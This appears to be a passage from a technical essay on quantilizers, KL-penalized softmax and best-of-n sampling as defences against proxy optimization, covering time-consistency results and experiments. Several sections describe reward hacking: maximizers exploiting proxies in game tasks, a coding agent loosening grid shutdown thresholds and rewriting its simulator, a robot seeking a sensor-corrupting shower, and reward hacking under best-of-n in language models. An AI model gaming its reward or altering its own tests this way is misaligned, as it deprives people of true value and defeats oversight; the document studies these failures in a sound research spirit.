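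A policy that ignores the past can also break a limit on whole plans. Carey points out that in tasks with many steps, an agent must quantilize over entire policies, so Carey's quantilizers rank each human demonstration as a whole. But a network that imitates individual actions from the best demonstrations may combine the start of one with the end of another. Suppose an agent imitates the pairs that add up to at least 1.5 in Taylor's games, but forgets its first number before it names the second. It gets each number's frequency right, but it can make pairs near (1, 1) 16 times as likely as γ does, which is twice the intended limit.

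### Starting again halfway through

An agent that quantilizes pairs has to remember its first number because the right second number depends on it. If it named 0.6, it should choose a second number between 0.9 and 1. If it named 1, it can choose any number above 0.5.

The agent names a first number x with 8(x − 0.5) times the probability density it has under γ. Multiplying this ratio by q = 0.125 gives x − 0.5, the top fraction the agent should use in the second game. This is the top 10% for x = 0.6 and the top half for x = 1. The range widens with x because an agent that has used more of its allowed ratio in the first game has less left for the second.

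If the agent instead starts over with q = 0.125, it names a second number above 0.875 whatever the first was. Its largest ratio for a pair is then 4 × 8 = 32 instead of 8. It has followed the correct rule at each stage but ended up with a plan it wouldn't have chosen at the start.

The same rule holds for conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of possible costs. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, show that CVaR is also the highest expected cost an adversary could cause without making any course of events more than 1/α times as likely. This is Taylor's cap, applied to an adversary who wants high costs instead of an agent that wants high scores. The factors by which the adversary changes the probabilities at successive steps multiply, so a large factor early leaves less room for later. Pflug and Pichler proved that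 the correct α for the remaining steps is the old α times the factor just used. Chow and colleagues therefore treat the current α as part of the state, so the agent can plan ahead without storing its whole history. A quantilizer could similarly carry forward only its current q.

In an example from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), the correct α rises from 0.1 to 1 after one transition, so the decision-maker should then stop being cautious. Similarly, a quantilizer that has used its full ratio on the first step should imitate γ from then on. Another approach applies CVaR with α = 0.1 afresh to the risk at every stage. This is consistent but can be extremely cautious. In the paper's example, it accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a remote chance of losing 5.

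Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, report that within a broad class of risk measures that includes CVaR, only the expected value and the maximum avoid this conflict, because only they equal the result of applying measures from that class one stage at a time. For quantilizers, these correspond to imitating γ and maximizing. An agent anywhere between the two needs to keep a record of how much of the ratio it has used.

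An agent can also make its behaviour look consistent by changing how it evaluates later choices. Shapiro and Li show that for almost any policy, as long as no other policy is uniformly better, someone can construct later risk measures that make sticking to it optimal. This kind of consistency is therefore weak evidence that a policy is good.

Kosoy's agents have a version of the same problem. A quantilizer's best policy in a Markov decision process depends on where it starts, unlike a maximizer's, because zγ depends on the starting state. Suppose people who start in an office spend 1% of their time in a workshop. An agent that starts in the office and spends 5% of its time in the workshop has a ratio of 5. If the agent recalculates when it reaches the workshop, as if it had started there, the new ratio leaves out how unlikely it was to get there. People who start in the workshop may spend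 most of their time in it, so staying no longer looks unusual. The agent can avoid this by computing its policy once at the start and keeping it.

### Why a KL penalty splits across steps

KL penalties avoid the problem because logarithms turn products into sums. For a first action a and a second action b,

log[P(a, b)/γ(a, b)] = log[P(a)/γ(a)] + log[P(b|a)/γ(b|a)].

Averaging both sides under P gives the chain rule for KL divergence. The divergence of a whole plan equals the divergence of the first step plus the expected divergence of the second step. Developers can therefore apply the penalty one step at a time, as Laidlaw and colleagues do when they write out the usual penalty for language models.

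In Taylor's games, softmax over pairs is the same as softmax in each game, because exp((x + y)/β) equals exp(x/β) × exp(y/β). More generally, if each action leads to a known next situation, the penalized value of the remaining steps is

W(now) = β × log Σ γ(a) × exp([U(a) + W(next)]/β).

The formula refers only to the future, so an agent that recalculates halfway through with the same β gets the policy it had planned to follow. It doesn't need to remember the ratios it has used.

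This is an advantage over quantilizing, but it doesn't protect against harmful patterns. With β = 1 in the ten-action example, softmax takes a1 6.32 times as often as γ does. Over ten steps, it is about 100 million times as likely as γ to take a1 every time, which is far worse than the factor of 169,000 from 0.3-quantilizing each step separately.

The chain rule also doesn't make a fixed limit on total KL divergence consistent. If the designers allow a total of 2, an agent that has used 1.5 must know that only 0.5 is left. A penalty doesn't require this tracking, because it weights each unit of divergence equally at every step.

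### Rectangular beliefs

Maximin expected utility, which ranks options by their expected utility under the worst prior in a set, leads to similar conflicts. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) illustrates this with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. The agent thinks the probability of blue is between 1/6 and 1/2. A bet on "blue or green" wins with probability 2/3, but a bet on "red or green" might win with probability only 1/2, so the agent prefers the first bet.

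Someone then draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is green. If it is green, both bets win. If it isn't green, the lowest probability of red is 0.4 and the lowest probability of blue is 1/3, so the agent now prefers the bet on "red or green". The agent knew in advance that it would end up either indifferent or preferring that bet, but it initially preferred the other one.

The conflict arises because the worst prior for one stage differs from the worst prior for another. Epstein and Schneider prove that a maximin agent with a fixed set of priors avoids such conflicts if and only if the set is rectangular and the agent updates each prior by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if combining one prior's beliefs about the next step with other priors' beliefs about later steps always produces a prior already in the set. Working backward from the last step then gives the same answer as evaluating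 the whole plan at the start.

Any set of priors can be made rectangular by adding the missing combinations, but this can have absurd results. In the urn example, the enlarged set lowers the value of betting on "blue or green" to 4/9, although the agent knows that 60 of the 90 balls would win. The value of "red or green" stays at 1/2, so the agent chooses that worse bet from the start, which makes it consistent.

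A similar change to the hidden costs would remove the benefit of quantilizing. Suppose the costs over ten steps total at most 5 on average under γ. If the opponent can use the full 5 at every step, the agent no longer needs to track how much of the 5 is left. But with k = 5 at each step, the best it can do is imitate γ, and its total guarantee falls from 73 to 5.

Rectangular beliefs make more sense when the agent's doubts concern each step separately. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a random walk in which the probability of moving up can be anywhere in a given range at every step, regardless of earlier moves. The corresponding case for a quantilizer is a series of unconnected choices, each with its own limit on hidden cost. The agent can then quantilize each step separately without conflict.

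Epstein and Schneider also discuss a weaker requirement from the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, whose agents consider every model within a certain KL divergence of a reference model. That set isn't rectangular, but the agents update it in a way that keeps the original plan optimal. The drawback is that their later choices can depend on events that might have happened but didn't, as with Machina's agents that count risks already borne.

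## Does softer optimization deliver more true value?

Designers can't tell from a worst-case guarantee how a rule will perform under the errors that proxies actually have, so they also need results about true value. The most pessimistic of these results concern maximizers so capable that acting with no information would produce more true value.

### When maximizing is worse than knowing nothing

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* compares two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy uses no information about the environment or about true value. A humanoid robot running an untrained neural network, for example, will fall over, which is useless but harmless. An uninformed goal is unrelated to true value, but the agent pursuing it knows exactly how the world works. A superintelligent robot that maximized the output of an untrained network might leave the world unrecognizable.

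The paper asks how much a proxy must convey about true value before a perfect maximizer does as well as the harmless robot. Its main theorem gives a lower bound in bits:

information ≥ (1/p) × [t log₂(t/x) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − x))].

Here t is the expected true value of the best uninformed policy, and x is the expected true value of maximizing the best uninformed goal, plus half its standard deviation. The factor p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which an agent can bring about any one specific outcome. It matters because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify roughly 1/p safe outcomes as backups. If the designers convey less information than the bound, the maximizer does worse than the uninformed policy.

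The bound is not always large. With t = 0.5, x = 0.01 and p = one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The paper reaches astronomical figures by supposing that specifying one outcome, such as the complete future record of a coding agent's prompts and logs, could take terabytes. But the expression in brackets depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long they take to describe. With t = 0.5, it reaches a terabyte only if x is about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. x could be that small if nearly all possible outcomes are meaningless noise, but the theorem doesn't establish that it is.

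The proof also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that people dislike one blackout wouldn't help predict whether they dislike the next. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups, where true value is the same within each group but independent between groups. Here p is the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. The paper argues that p stays small because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This is plausible for narrow groups, but p would be large for a group as broad as "the power stays on", because a capable agent could almost always reach it.

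Both theorems also assume that the designers fix the proxy in advance and that what people value is independent of what the environment makes possible. They describe how competence can turn a harmless error into a disaster, but they are weaker evidence about how often this will happen. In the paper's example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrites the simulator, whereas an agent making random edits would get almost no changes accepted.

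### Goldilocks' Law

The paper's more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law, is that even a proxy with very little information can help if the agent stays close enough to uninformed behaviour. In the theorem, a KL penalty keeps the agent close to that behaviour.

A KL-penalized agent follows a softmax, which makes this less surprising. As 1/β increases, the agent's average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy score and true value under its current probabilities. An agent that starts from γ gains at first if the two are positively correlated under γ, however weakly. It stops gaining when they are no longer correlated among the actions it now tends to take. This result guarantees little more than an initial gain, which may be tiny, and it doesn't determine where to stop raising 1/β.

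The three-output generator from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* illustrates the whole course. Its proxy is positively correlated with acceptability under the original generator, but the paper proves that training with a weak enough KL penalty lowers average acceptability from 0.743 towards the maximizer's 0.4. In between, acceptability rises before it falls, and the same happens with the other soft rules:

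| Rule | Best setting | Average acceptability at that setting | Worse than the original generator if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 4 | 0.844 | n is 19 or more |
| Softmax | β = 0.035 | 0.862 | β is below 0.008 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.51 | 0.880 | q is below 0.064 |

No other rule can beat the best quantilizer in a comparison like this one, because the other rules are mixtures of quantilizers. Best-of-2, for example, behaves here exactly like an agent that imitates the generator 49% of the time, acts as a 0.51-quantilizer 50% of the time, and maximizes 1% of the time. Any rule whose probability ratio never falls as the proxy score rises is also a mixture of quantilizers. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the ratios of the actions from highest score to lowest, and the top j actions have a total probability of Q under γ, the mixture gives weight (rⱼ − rⱼ₊₁) × Q to the quantilizer that keeps those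 j actions.

A mixture of quantilizers can't have a higher expected true value than the best quantilizer in it, by the same averaging argument that critics use against quantilizers. Softmax and best-of-n are such mixtures, so neither can beat a quantilizer with the right q. But finding the right q takes knowledge of true value, and sometimes the right q is so small that the quantilizer is a maximizer. With q = 0.05 in this example, the quantilizer gets 0.70, which is worse than sampling directly from the generator.

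### Early tests of quantilizers

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents that observe the wrong reward in some states. One of their examples is a house robot that gets maximum reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. Their quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays in it. Its cutoff is therefore a level of observed reward rather than a probability, as in Taylor's quantilizer.

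Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a fraction f of the states have the wrong reward, and for every δ at least a share 1 − δ of the states are worth δ or more. In the worst case, the misleading states are worthless and make up f/(1 − δ) of the agent's options, so its average true reward is at least

δ × [1 − f/(1 − δ)].

This lower bound is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand is misleading (f = 0.001), the agent averages at least 0.94. Under nearly the same conditions, a Bayesian agent that maximizes expected true reward can get almost none, because its prior may favour a misleading state. A Bayesian could object that this is again a worst case. Everitt and colleagues agree that randomizing would achieve nothing if misleading states were scattered at random, but in their examples the errors occur in exactly the states the agent seeks out.

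They also ran agents for a million steps on a small grid. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, a few goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the rest had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. Q-learning, a standard method, represents the maximizer.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
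| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

An agent that chose evenly among the goal tiles and the misleading tile would average 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72, which is close to the results for δ = 0.2. Individual runs varied widely around these averages, since an agent that settles on one tile does either well or very badly. The formula gives δ = 0.8 for this grid and guarantees 0.64 if high rewards are plentiful. They aren't plentiful with a single goal tile, and the agent averaged 0.05.

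Everitt and colleagues conclude that softmax gives no comparable protection. In their example, one action leads to an honest state worth almost 1, and many other actions lead to a misleading state. Softmax nearly always ends up in the misleading state, while the quantilizer goes to each state half the time. This difference comes from the base distribution, because the quantilizer chooses between states while softmax chooses between actions. A softmax agent that chose between the two states would also split its choices almost evenly.

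Carey tested quantilizers on three harder tasks in 2019, using human demonstrations as γ:

| Task | Proxy | True value | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Finishing quickly | 901 |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | Forward lean | Time upright plus distance | About 3,800 |
| Video pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 |

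The maximizers exploited the proxy in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without heading for the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent kept the ball bouncing between two bumpers indefinitely. Quantilizers with q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01 got more true value than the maximizers in each one.

The quantilizers compared much less favorably with plain imitation. Only the hopping robot with q = 0.01 clearly beat an agent that copied all the demonstrations, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too generous. The pattern also doesn't match the theory, which gives a useful guarantee only for pinball, where the proxy never underrates an action. Carey's agents were neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations,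 so they only approximated true quantilizers. With q = 0.01, the pinball agent would have had about four games to learn from.

### Best-of-n sampling in language models

Developers can raise n in best-of-n sampling without retraining anything, so it is easy to observe how proxy and true reward diverge. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) used 12,600 responses from a small language model to each of 800 prompts. A reward model trained on human preferences stood in for true value. The proxies were much smaller reward models trained to copy its preferences, in some runs on data with 25% of the labels corrupted.

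Proxy reward kept rising with n, the number of samples. In some runs true reward rose, peaked and then fell, and in others the proxy was so bad that the original model was the best choice. Where true reward peaked, stopping at the right n avoided the decline, as did soft best-of-n, which applies softmax to the n samples, with a well-chosen β. In a controlled test, the proxy was exact except for the top 5% of responses, where higher proxy scores meant lower true reward. Well-tuned soft best-of-n got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n in this test once n reached about 50.

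Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true reward can change direction at most once as n grows, whatever the true reward function is. This is too strong, because true reward can change direction twice. Suppose a response is worth 1 if its proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. Average true reward rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.60 at n = 3, falls to 0.01 by n = 50, and then climbs towards 1.

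Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a more careful version. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at quantile u of the proxy score, where u = 1 is the top. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of

∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du,

with u running from 0 to 1, and this can't change direction more often than Q does. If Q rises to a single peak, so does the average, and developers can stop at the first n that brings no improvement. With n = 64, nearly half of all selected responses come from the top 1% of scores, a region that hardly affects a proxy's overall accuracy.

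A quantilizer's true reward is the average of Q over its top fraction q. To find out whether best-of-n is at risk, Gui and colleagues subtract the overall average of Q from its average near the top. This difference is how much more true reward a quantilizer gets than imitation does.

The shape of Q near the top depends on the proxy's errors. If the errors are normal and independent of true reward, more samples always increase average true reward. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off. For example, if responses are worth 0 or 1 with equal probability and the errors have a scale of 1, no n raises average true reward above 0.73. With heavy-tailed errors, true reward eventually falls back to the average under γ, as it does for agents with a score threshold. If errors are largest for bad responses, even normal errors can make best-of-n worse than random choice. In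 one simulation with this failure, the proxy still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

Real reward models did better than these results might suggest. Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics questions, then scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models were given both question and answer, no decline in accuracy was large enough to rule out chance. One reward model clearly failed when it was given only the answers to the harder set. Its accuracy peaked when it selected from 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower when it selected from 256. Across 65 other combinations of tasks and reward models, failures were rare and all involved writing code.

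However, those 65 tests had only 32 responses per prompt, while Khalaf and colleagues had 12,600 and used deliberately weak proxies. A curve that rises up to n = 32 doesn't show what happens at n = 10,000. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, one set of heavy-tailed errors showed no decline up to n = 512 because the decline would have come at a larger n.

Training a model against a proxy can do more damage than sampling. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, true reward fell by almost half without a penalty and rose slightly with one. As in Carey's tasks, softer optimization prevented a large loss but improved only slightly on the original policy.

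### A softer rule or a better proxy?

Choosing a good n, β or q requires some measurements of true value. Khalaf and colleagues need them to locate the peak, and Gui and colleagues need them to estimate Q. Designers could instead use the same measurements to improve the proxy, and we can't learn which use would help more from experiments that give every rule the same proxy.

In the three-output example, a very small change in the proxy determines whether the maximizer or the quantilizer gets more true value. The proxy gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature. With 61% on acceptability, the maximizer still picks the worst output every time and gets 0.4, but with 62% it picks the best one every time and gets 0.9, more than any soft rule achieves. The 0.51-quantilizer gets 0.88 in both cases. Designers who know they have passed the threshold therefore gain more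 true value from a better proxy than from a softer rule, but the proxy's overall accuracy hardly changes at the threshold, so they can't use it to check whether they have passed.

Gui and colleagues find that if a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, making it more accurate moves the peak to a larger n but doesn't prevent the decline. Similarly, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a pessimistic form of best-of-n, cites earlier evidence that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

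An agent that can check its rewards independently can do better than a quantilizer. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that can also learn a state's reward from a different state, as when the house robot asks a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is really worth so much. If the agent can check every state from a place known to be reliable, or from more than twice as many places as could be wrong, it can work out the true rewards. It should then maximize them, and its average loss will shrink towards zero over time. A quantilizer that relies on the original rewards will keep choosing the shower some of the time.
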